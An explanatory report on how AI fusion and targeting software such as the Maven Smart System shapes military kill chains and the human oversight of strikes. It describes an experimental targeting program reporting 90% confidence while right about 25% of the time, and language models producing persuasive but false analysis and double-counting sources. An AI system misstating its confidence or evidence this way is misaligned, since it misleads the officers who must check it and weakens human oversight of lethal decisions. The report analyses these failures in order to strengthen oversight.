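# AI intelligence fusion and decentralised military decisions: what speed may cost in human oversight

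## From sensor to strike: the steps, the people and the terms

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to act against and matching each choice with a weapon or some other means. Armed forces now do much of this with software. *Intelligence fusion* software combines reports from several sensors and databases (satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted radio signals, old intelligence files) into one account of what is where. A *decision-support system* informs or recommends a decision that a person still makes. The two are often combined, as in the Maven Smart System, the US military's main fusion and targeting platform, built by Palantir.

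Armies want these systems largely because they save time. Many also want the unit that holds the data to decide for itself, without waiting for headquarters. Both changes shorten the time between seeing something and striking it, when somebody might notice that the vehicle on the screen is a school bus. Some of the time saved was surely spent on needless copying, waiting and telephoning. It is harder to establish whether the changes also reduce *human oversight*, a person's real ability to check, question and refuse what a machine proposes.

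### One target, six steps

The *decision cycle* runs from detecting something to acting on it and assessing the result. Soldiers call the targeting version the "kill chain", and US forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force. He predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

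*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US armed services, gives mobile missiles as an example of a target that a staff knows to exist but has not located. For a truck that carries a ballistic missile, the *find* step begins when a drone or satellite picks up a vehicle of about the right shape where analysts expected launchers to be hidden. An intelligence analyst decides whether the detection deserves a closer look. It may turn out to be nothing, or something that belongs on the no-strike list, the register of schools and other places that forces must leave alone.

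To *fix* the truck, the staff turn more sensors on it until they have identified it and located it precisely enough for a weapon. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* puts fusion at this step. A radar return, a photograph and a radio signal can confirm one another only if they come from the same object. The analysts also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach. Then they *track* it. In the technical sense, a track is the software's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. If the truck drives under a bridge and two trucks come out, the track breaks, and the analysts have to fix or even find the target again.

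The fourth step, confusingly, is also called *target*, and most of the formal checking happens there. A targeting officer proposes a weapon and an aim point and estimates the harm to people and buildings nearby. Staff compare the proposal with the no-strike list and with the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. A military lawyer advises on those rules and on the law of war, but the commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power, makes the decision. *Vetting* means checking that a proposed target is what the records say it is and that forces may lawfully strike it. (American manuals split this job between intelligence agencies, which "vet" the facts, and operations staff, who "validate" the target against law and orders.) The US Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest of the six because it has so many requirements.

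At *engage*, the order goes to an aircrew or a gun battery, and identification continues during the attack in case something has changed. At *assess*, sensors observe the result. Under American doctrine, this first observation generally cannot justify a second attack, except after a confirmed miss.

The steps can overlap. When an armed drone makes the detection, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that finding and fixing may happen at almost the same time, followed by a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". All of this is doctrine, which records how commanders want their staffs to work and is not evidence of what a staff did in a particular operation.

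### Planned for months, or struck within minutes

*Deliberate targeting* covers targets that a staff knows about in advance. US regional commands keep databases of possible targets in peacetime, with a folder of intelligence on each. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the work is divided. The intelligence directorate builds the database, which has thousands of entries, and the no-strike list. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and the operations staff write orders for the units. The order for a single day's flying takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so an air headquarters usually has about five in progress at different stages. The commander can approve the target list, reject it, or approve it with changes.

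*Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that turn up too late for that. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of one case from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned. Software can shorten that part of the process, but it can't make the aircraft fly faster. The timings alone don't show how much of the 48 minutes was spent testing the sighting and how much was spent reaching the right people.

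US doctrine sets the same standard of care for deliberate and dynamic targeting, but dynamic decisions rest on less evidence. The US Air Force holds that the two differ in the timing of their steps, not in substance. Yet it warns that compressing the cycle leaves too little time for detailed coordination, so staff may give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops rises. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise write that the same diligence applies, though staff may describe a fleeting target in less detail before the strike.

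Some ways of saving time do not reduce checking, however. Both manuals advise staffs to decide as much as possible beforehand, including which targets matter, what risk to civilians is acceptable and who may give the order. A strike that takes ten minutes may therefore depend on weeks of preparation. The manuals also advise running steps in parallel and giving authority to whoever best understands the situation. Checks on planned targets may have been thorough but are sometimes out of date. A building's use can change without its target folder being updated, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to object if considerable time has passed since a target was validated.

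### Why armies believe the faster side wins

The usual justification for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a contest between sides that each repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop"). The side that completes its loop faster changes the situation while its opponent is still responding to the previous one. The opponent's moves then come too late to fit the situation, and the confusion grows with each round. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd spoke of operating "inside" the enemy's loop from at least the mid-1970s and still described a plain sequence of four steps as late as 1989. *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 1995) contains a more complicated sketch, in which deciding and acting feed back into observing, and new information meets previous experience in the "orient" step. In this version, a fast loop gives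 no advantage if the orientation is mistaken.

The current term is "decision advantage". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, defines it as making more and better decisions than the enemy, at a faster rate. The speed of decisions is usually easier to measure than their quality, which may be part of why speed gets so much of the attention.

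### Who decides, and what the decision consists of

*Decentralised decision-making* means letting the unit that holds the data decide, within limits its commander set in advance. One argument for it is that an enemy will jam or cut communications, so a unit that has to ask permission may be unable to act. Another is the volume of strikes. Tollast and colleagues point out that British ministers and senior officials grew used to close involvement in sensitive strikes during the campaigns against terrorism, and that this cannot continue in a war with hundreds of strikes a day. Most decisions would then fall to mid-level or even junior commanders. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, goes further and argues that letting fighters at "the Edge" turn data into targets with the help of AI could raise capacity more than tenfold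 without any more human targeting staff. If so, each target would get less than a tenth of the human attention it gets now, unless the software takes over work that people now do.

Delegation and automation can each occur without the other. A lieutenant with only a radio and a map can hold delegated authority, and a central headquarters can work through a list generated by software.

Delegation also does not settle what the person has to do. A person may have to approve each strike (a human "in the loop"), or the machine may proceed by itself while a person can only interrupt it (a human "on the loop"). The difference matters most when the person is distracted or the link fails, because a strike that needs approval then waits, while one that a person can only interrupt goes ahead. Autonomous weapons need no approval for each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which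 has a mandate from states to protect people in war, describes them as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated them. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly whom or what they will hit.

Decision-support systems formally belong to the first arrangement, but the boundary is less firm than it looks. Tollast and colleagues found "automation by default, human by exception" among the strategic principles of Britain's Defence Targeting Enterprise. They also describe how a drone could investigate something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates to an artillery unit with nobody in between.

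### How people go wrong with machine advice

Keeping a person in the chain helps only if that person adds something. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people do this even when other available information contradicts the output, and more so under stress. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher and the officer approves the strike. In an *omission error*, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a family walks into the target building, the software does not flag them, and nobody is watching the video.

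The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of correct machine advice. An officer who dismisses an accurate warning that the vehicle is friendly has exercised judgement badly. Trying to correct automation bias by simply teaching people to distrust the screen could therefore also lead to deaths.

### What makes approval real

In its submission, the ICRC warns of the "human rubber stamp", a person who launches an attack based solely on a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. *AI in military decision support systems* (2025), a review, raises the same concern that people may make the final decision with too little involvement and critical thought. Four conditions, drawn partly from writing about decision support and partly from writing about autonomous weapons, distinguish real approval from rubber-stamping.

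The person needs enough time to engage critically with the output. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, ask for "adequate time and space" to do so, but don't say how much. Tollast and colleagues cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If one person spent twenty minutes on each, that would take 1,000 hours of work daily, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. (Not every identified target leads to a strike, so the real need might be smaller.) The team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors with weapons, wants legal and ethical assurance to "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards by their nature slow things down. They are right that extra checks take time, but the amount varies enormously. Software can compare coordinates with a no-strike list almost instantly,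 whereas a person needs longer to form a judgement. Many practitioners told the same researchers that they doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards, because adversaries who ignore the rules would gain from the delay. This objection concerns the value of oversight in battle, not how long it takes.

The person also needs information from outside the machine. Zhou and Greipl recommend checking the output against data from another source, and ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) says that commanders must base their decisions on information from all available sources. The other source must be independent. Two displays that draw on the same database are one source, however different they look, and a second analyst who reads the same out-of-date folder as the first will confirm the first analyst's conclusion.

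The third condition is knowing the machine's limits. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which concerns autonomous weapons, includes an understanding of both the system and its operating environment. An officer could do a good deal with a plain statement of how often the system mistakes tankers for launchers at night in this kind of terrain, without knowing how the software works inside. But such figures go out of date. The ICRC observes that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to behave in ways the other does not expect.

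Finally, the person must have the authority to refuse and be able to use it. American commanders formally have this authority. A junior officer may have it too but face consequences for using it, especially where superiors count output. The slides for the Digital Targeting Web, for example, included a goal of the form "XX targets in XX time". If a unit never refuses a proposal, somebody should find out why. The unit may be rubber-stamping, or earlier vetting may have removed the bad proposals.

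The four conditions describe whether a person had a fair chance of catching an error. A decision may still be wrong when all four are met, and a strike may still hit the right truck when none are.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether faster cycles leave people that chance. Theory can show when, under its assumptions, a quick decision should beat a better-informed one. Experiments can isolate the effect of time pressure or bad advice, usually with little at stake for the participants. Exercises provide timings. Reports from wars describe use under real danger, but often rely on witnesses who have an interest in how the story is told. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail but cannot show how common such failures are. Laws and military orders set out what the approving officer must do, though actual practice may differ.

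## How software combines reports from many sensors, and where errors enter

The Maven Smart System is a useful running example because a fair amount about it is now public. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir later built the display that shows the results. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the copy at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has gained many more since.

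Before Maven, analysts moved between unconnected systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that 97% of the work was gathering data and 3% was analysing it. If that is roughly right, software can save a great deal of time without reducing the checking. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

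People use "fusion" for two different things. The software may only draw all the feeds on one map, leaving an analyst to combine them by eye, or it may combine them itself and display a single conclusion. Public descriptions of Maven concentrate on what its users see and do, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the combining Maven does. The steps below describe how such software generally works.

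### Finding the truck in the picture

Engineers train a detection model on thousands of images in which people have marked the objects of interest. For each new image, the model outputs rectangles, each with a label such as "launcher" and a score between 0 and 1. The software displays only detections that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed launchers.

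In video, the model may find the truck in one frame and lose it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, the journalist whose book is the source of much of what outsiders know about the project. Manson recounts that in Somalia the first markings flickered so distractingly that the analysts soon stopped using them. The team also had to choose between marking a person with a box and with a coloured blob, but the blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. In later trials with small unmanned boats, sea spray on the lens sometimes made the software lose the ship it was following. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven's map now outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue.

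It is difficult to find out how often the labels are right. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure of about 80% accuracy from one week after combat trials began in the Middle East at the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be correct, since the terrain differed and the counting method may have too.

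In the best-known figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also gives 60% and 30%, but for identifying tanks in good weather and in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the 60% and 84% figures and adds that the training images came disproportionately from deserts. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, notes that accuracy also drops in deserts when weather abruptly changes how the terrain looks. At least two of the three sources for the 60% figure rely on the same Bloomberg report, and the third probably does too, so they are not three independent confirmations.

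A detector that does worse than analysts can still be useful, because nobody would otherwise look at most of the images. A satellite company told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. But if the software misses a large share of what is in an area, an officer who assumes that it searched thoroughly may make omission errors.

No newer figures of this kind seem to be public, and accounts from 2026 still use the numbers from 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's vision models, claims "high accuracy" for them in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 it announced a scheme for accrediting such models. Via Satellite (2024) quotes the agency's director as saying that accreditation evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models. Accreditation is therefore some evidence of competent testing, but it does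 not provide an error rate. The agency had granted two accreditations by 2025, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, and it has since invited companies to a 90-day accreditation process.

Today's models are very likely better than those of 2024, because vision software in general has improved and Maven's developers worked closely with its users. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had degraded an algorithm and got the developers to improve it. Outsiders can't say how much the models have improved. In November 2026 experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more information with the public, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

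### Deciding whether two reports concern the same truck

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck at noon and, ten minutes later, a radar picks up a vehicle eight kilometres up the road. To decide whether this is the same truck, the software takes the truck's last known position and speed, predicts where it should be by now, and draws a region around that prediction. The region grows with every minute without a report. If the radar report falls inside the region, the software treats it as a possible match for the truck's existing track. Otherwise, it starts a new track.

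This works well on an empty road, but in traffic several vehicles fall inside the region. The software must then either pick the pairing that fits best overall or keep several possible pairings until later reports support one over the others. Distinguishing features would help, but the sensors may not measure the same ones. A radar, for example, can measure speed very well but cannot detect colour.

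After matching a report to a track, the software updates the track by averaging the predicted and reported positions, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. The standard method is called a Kalman filter. If the prediction puts the truck 1,000 metres past a bridge and the radar puts it at 1,060 metres, each with a typical error of 30 metres, the new estimate is 1,030 metres, with a typical error of about 21 metres. That smaller error is correct only if the errors in the prediction and the radar report are unrelated.

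A wrong match is hard to notice. If the software adds a farm lorry's radar return to the launcher's track, it also labels the lorry a launcher. It then bases its next prediction on the lorry's position, so later reports of the lorry will fit the track.

### Deciding what the truck is

To assign an identity, the software needs a rule for combining evidence. The usual one is Bayes's rule, which is simplest in odds. A 10% chance that a vehicle is a launcher means odds of 1 to 9, or one launcher for every nine other vehicles. Each report then changes the odds by multiplication:

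**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a report occurs when the vehicle is a launcher than when it is something else. If a detector labels 60% of real launchers "launcher" but also 15% of other vehicles, its ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4. One "launcher" report moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4 in 13, or 31%.

Counting vehicles gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the detector labels 60 of them as launchers, along with 135 of the other 900 vehicles. Only 60 of the 195 labelled vehicles are launchers, so most of the labels are wrong even though the detector finds most of the launchers. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 15%, the ratio would be 60 and the probability 87%. An officer therefore can't judge how far to believe a yellow box from the published 60% alone, even if that figure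 means the share of real objects that Maven finds, which is unclear. The officer would also need the false-alarm rate and some idea of how common launchers are in the area.

Suppose a second report also has a ratio of 4. If it is independent of the first, the odds become 16:9 and the probability 64%. But suppose both reports repeat one sighting, which reached headquarters once as a video detection and again as a line in an intelligence summary. The summary would have contained that line whether or not the detection was correct, so given the first report, the second has a ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 31%. Software that multiplies the odds by 4 anyway makes an error engineers call double counting, and rates the vehicle as more likely than not to be a launcher, at 64%.

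Some reports are only partly independent. Two detection models trained on the same desert photographs will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between a camera and a radio intercept. If the second report is given a ratio of 2, the combined probability is 47%. Choosing that ratio requires knowing how the errors are related, and often nobody does.

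Correct arithmetic also can't supply evidence that the sensors never collected. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of a survivor who lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as an enemy vehicle.

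### One sighting, many messages

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists common reasons why two data streams are not independent. The same disturbance may affect both, both may start from the same map or earlier estimate, or one may already contain measurements from the other. The last is hard to avoid in a military network, because units with poor connections often can't send raw video and send conclusions instead.

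In a hypothetical case, a drone unit sees a truck and rates it 31% likely to be a launcher. It reports this to headquarters and a neighbouring artillery battery. The battery has not seen the truck, but forwards the report to headquarters in its own format. Headquarters now has messages from two units, so it raises its estimate twice and sends everyone a figure of 64%. The drone unit treats that figure as new evidence and raises its own estimate to 88%, although nobody has looked at the truck since the first sighting.

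The danger grows quickly with the size of the network. Ten units form 45 pairs that might exchange reports, a hundred form 4,950, and a report can pass through several units before it comes back. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) notes that in large and complex networks it is generally impossible to work out how all the pieces of information depend on one another. Decentralised decision-making can help or hurt here. A unit that acts on its own video at least knows what it saw. A unit that acts on the shared picture may be relying on one stranger's sighting, multiplied, with no staff in between to notice that all the messages came from the same drone. (A busy central staff might not notice either.)

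The most direct protection is to record where data came from. If every report identifies the original sensor and the time of observation, software can spot repeats and discard them. Manson told Hendrix that, according to people she had spoken to, systems like Maven tag every piece of data so that investigators can trace it afterwards. Tags help only if every system along the way preserves them, and a person who retypes a report into a summary may leave them out. Maven also restricts data by the user's role and clearance, according to Probasco. This lets allies share one system, but it could also mean that an officer sees a conclusion without being allowed to see its origin.

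*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that units send one another only new information, meaning the difference between a measurement and what they had predicted, instead of their whole conclusion. This reduces the overlap but doesn't always remove it.

For cases where nobody knows how two estimates are related, engineers have *covariance intersection*, a method that goes back to work by Jeffrey Uhlmann in the 1990s. Let P₁ and P₂ be the variances of two position estimates (the square of the typical error). Ordinary fusion adds up the full precision of both: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. Covariance intersection gives each estimate only a share, and the shares must sum to one:

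**1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, with w between 0 and 1**

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the simplest case, two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, the combined variance is a half. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, since the estimates may agree only because they repeat the same information. For the truck past the bridge, the typical error would stay at 30 metres instead of shrinking to 21. The method can still help with real positions, because they have more than one dimension. Combining a radar that is good at distance with a camera that is good at direction can give a better estimate than either alone.

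According to *State Estimation* (2026), the method never understates the error, whichever w the engineer chooses. But it is pessimistic, because it treats all reports as fully correlated and can't use whatever independent information they contain. Applied to the launcher, the same idea would give 31% for two reports with a ratio of 4, even when they were independent and the right answer was 64%. A staff that sends another drone to look only when the probability exceeds one half would then ignore a good lead. The guarantee fails if each sensor understates its own error, because the combined estimate will then understate it too.

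Much current research looks for methods between assuming that reports have independent errors and assuming nothing about how those errors are correlated. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, consider the problem mature when the correlation is completely unknown, but still open when it is partly known. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines one approach, which divides each report's error into a part that other reports may share and a part that is independent, so that the software can make full use of the independence.

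Engineers can also test whether a system is overconfident. If the software gives a typical error of 30 metres but new reports repeatedly place the object 100 metres from the estimated position, the software's error estimate is too small. This test works for positions because the next measurement comes soon, but whether a target was correctly identified may become clear only after the strike, if at all.

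### From a track to a file and a weapon

Once the software has a position and a label, it can search the records for a known missile unit, an existing target folder or a no-strike entry at that place. If the coordinates match a record, the software brings in whatever the record contains, however old. The Minab school strike, discussed below, involved a stale record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* contrasts the speed of the new AI tools with the ageing infrastructure behind such records. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS.

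Some targeting experts want software to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This would provide an independent second source and add almost no time except for records that needed review. Public maps have their own errors and gaps, so a match would be only weak evidence that a record was correct.

The final step is to choose a weapon. CSIS reports that in Pentagon demonstrations, the user selects a detection, and Maven proposes nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The proposals also include munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This may well be the most dependable step, because armed forces know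 where their own aircraft are and how much fuel they carry. But the ranking assumes the target is correct, so it does not fix earlier errors, such as mistaking a vehicle for a launcher.

Automation can take over most of what remains. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan about a strike in which their platform sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 describes a similar trend. Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a person took part. Computers were taking over three of them, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. Whoever gives the final approval receives the results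 of detection, matching, identification and record search as one item, and fewer people have looked at the parts.

### What language models add

Maven's newer layer consists of language models, the technology behind chatbots. CSIS describes three of the tools. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build small functions without writing code. A model can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Palantir has shown detections from other companies' systems flowing into Maven, where an AI agent analysed them and suggested next steps. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson says Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Livingstone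 says the model ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

During the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026, usage peaked at about 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day. CSIS estimated that there were about 80,000 users, which works out to about 250,000 tokens each on the peak day. Breaking Defense gives that figure as a heavy day for one person using AI to write code. Much of the total was presumably input to the models rather than text generated for people.

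According to Manson, in GZERO Media (2026), language models raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in speed, but it cites an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two reports are probably one piece of evidence. It is unclear from either account how much checking a "processed" target had received.

Language models that summarise intelligence reports make double counting harder to prevent. Covariance intersection can't be applied to prose reports because it needs numbers with stated errors. Given three reports, a model may write that several sources place a launcher at the site, when all three rely on the same drone. A careful human analyst can make the same mistake, but handles fewer reports. The Brennan Center also warns that such models produce false analysis that sounds persuasive, which makes commanders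 more likely to accept it under the pressure of war. When image-recognition software mislabels a tractor, a person can at least check the label against the picture.

Users may also have little time to learn a model's typical errors. The original model was Anthropic's Claude, but after a dispute over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. What staff have learned about Claude's errors may not apply to its successor.

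### What the reviewer can see

The errors described so far fall into four types, and an officer looking at the screen is much more likely to catch some than others.

A *wrong detection* is the easiest error to catch. If the software draws a box around a water tanker and labels it "launcher", a person who opens the image at full size can see the mistake, provided the image is clear enough and, if it is a radar image, the person is trained to read it. Objects the software misses have no box, so they never come up for review.

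In a *wrong match*, each report is accurate but the software links them incorrectly. The noon photograph does show a launcher, and the radar did follow a vehicle to the village, but that vehicle was not the launcher. If the software joins the two reports into one continuous line on the map, an officer sees no reason to doubt it. An officer could become suspicious if the map instead showed the gap between the reports, the time of each, and the other vehicles nearby.

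The officer can't recognise a *stale record* on a screen that shows only the record and its coordinates, because the building is still where the file puts it and an old entry looks the same as a new one. A date helps only if it shows when somebody last looked at the place, since a clerk may have edited the file last week without new imagery. The blue outlines are less reassuring than they seem because they also come from records, and a school missing from the no-strike list gets no outline. To find a stale record, the officer needs a recent picture or some other source outside the database.

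The fourth fault is *confidence shown without its basis*. In a test that the US Air Force described in 2021, an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time but assigned 90% confidence to its answers. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that the developers had trained it on a single missile seen at an angle, while the test showed it several missiles from almost directly above. In odds, 90% is 9 to 1 and 25% is 1 to 3, so the program overstated its odds of being right by a factor of 27. The officer can see the 90%, but not that the training pictures came from the wrong angle. The double counting behind the 64% is hidden in the same way.

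A score is trustworthy if, for example, about 90% of past detections scored at 90% in similar conditions turned out to be right. Developers can check this and show the result next to the score, along with how many separate sensors the score was based on. Manson describes an initially sceptical army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", though he could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. His clicks alone don't show whether he had good reason to trust the system or had stopped checking.

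In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey proposes keeping each use of AI narrow, so that operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the result should look like and can second-guess it. That seems sound for a detector that looks for one type of vehicle, but it is much harder to apply to an assistant that has processed ten thousand reports its operators haven't read.

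## What theory predicts: deciding close to the sensor, with less time to check

A lieutenant who drove past a building yesterday may know that it is now a clinic, while an officer at headquarters can't tell from a database entry that it changed hands last year. Moving the decision to the lieutenant's unit could therefore save time and improve the checking. But it could also make the checking worse, because most of the people whose job is to raise objections work at headquarters. Theory can identify what determines which effect is larger, but it can't settle the question.

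### The case for deciding where the data is

The usual argument starts with jammed or cut communications. In Breaking Defense (2023), US Army general Milford Beagle describes how to prepare for them. If a commander can transmit only once, or not at all, subordinates have to act on their understanding of what the commander wants to achieve.

A link that still works may be too slow to carry the evidence. Suppose a drone records ten minutes of video at 5 megabits per second, and jamming has cut its unit's radio link to 100 kilobits per second. Sending the video would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. A one-megabyte photograph would take 80 seconds, and a text message with a position, a time and the word "launcher" would take a fraction of a second. Headquarters could receive the conclusion almost at once but would wait hours for the video needed to check it. An officer who sees only the text message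 before approving the decision adds delay but very little oversight.

Headquarters are also targets. Enemies find command posts mainly through their radio and network traffic, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, which warns that commanders who keep micromanaging over the air will be "systematically wiped out". *Breaking Defense* reports that American command posts have even more equipment that gives off radio waves than Russian ones. Delegation is one remedy. *War on the Rocks* describes another, in which a commander works from a few vehicles near the front while most of the staff take part by satellite, sometimes from another country. This would keep the lawyer and the analysts involved, but it depends on the satellite link, which the enemy is trying to cut.

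### From Prussian orders to "power to the edge"

*Mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates, is much older than the software. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Prussian officers who concluded, after Napoleon beat them at Jena, that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought the advantage of constant personal intervention "largely illusory", because a commander who does other people's work has no time left for his own. The German army wrote mission command into its regulations in 1888. The U.S. Army says it uses the approach because no single person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with the number of them.

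The manual says commanders should identify the decisions that only they may make. Before deciding how much freedom to give subordinates, they should consider the risk, the unit's training and the legal and ethical ambiguity of the situation. They should deal with ethical risk at the higher level as far as possible. They can delegate authority, but they stay responsible for what subordinates do with it. A commander who applied this to targeting might let a gun battery attack artillery firing from open fields without asking for approval, but require approval from above for a strike on an apartment block.

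The revival of mission command in the American forces dates from a 2012 white paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to War on the Rocks. The 2019 manual also implements a NATO standard on commanding allied land forces, so the allies presumably accept at least the outline of mission command. *Mission Command* (Daniels, 2025) explains that the US Air Force has also adopted the idea and regards it as a product of trust.

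*Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003), a book written for the Pentagon, adapted the idea to computer networks. The "edge" is where an organisation meets its surroundings, which in an army means the patrol or the gun crew. Alberts and Hayes want to give these people access to all available information and remove procedures that commanders once needed to keep units out of each other's way. Commanders would state their intent, distribute resources, and set rules of engagement that the troops "implement themselves". In the book's example, a car approaches a corporal's roadblock fast late at night and doesn't slow down. The corporal has to decide whether to shoot without knowing whether the people inside are civilians or attackers who may kill the unit. Headquarters couldn't decide in time, but it could have told the corporal beforehand about similar incidents.

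The book's foreword calls a secure, trusted, high-capacity network available everywhere the "entry fee", whereas armies now argue for delegation on the assumption that the network will fail. A unit with a good network can see what headquarters sees, but it has less need to decide alone. If the link is cut, it has to decide alone and knows little beyond what its own sensors show. An army therefore can't expect the same strike to benefit from both shared information and the ability to act without the network.

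The book also does not show that deciding locally is always faster. It describes an experiment by Harold Leavitt and Homa Bahrami in which groups had to solve a puzzle that needed a piece of information from every member. One group had a traditional hierarchy with a boss, while the members of another communicated in a circle. The hierarchy was faster, but only its boss was happy, and the circle had better morale and learned faster. Alberts and Hayes think that a full network would remove the need to choose between speed and adaptability. An army division is very different from a small group solving a puzzle, but targeting often also requires combining information held in different places. When the evidence about one truck is divided between a satellite, a radar and an old file, a central staff may well combine it sooner than several units asking one another.

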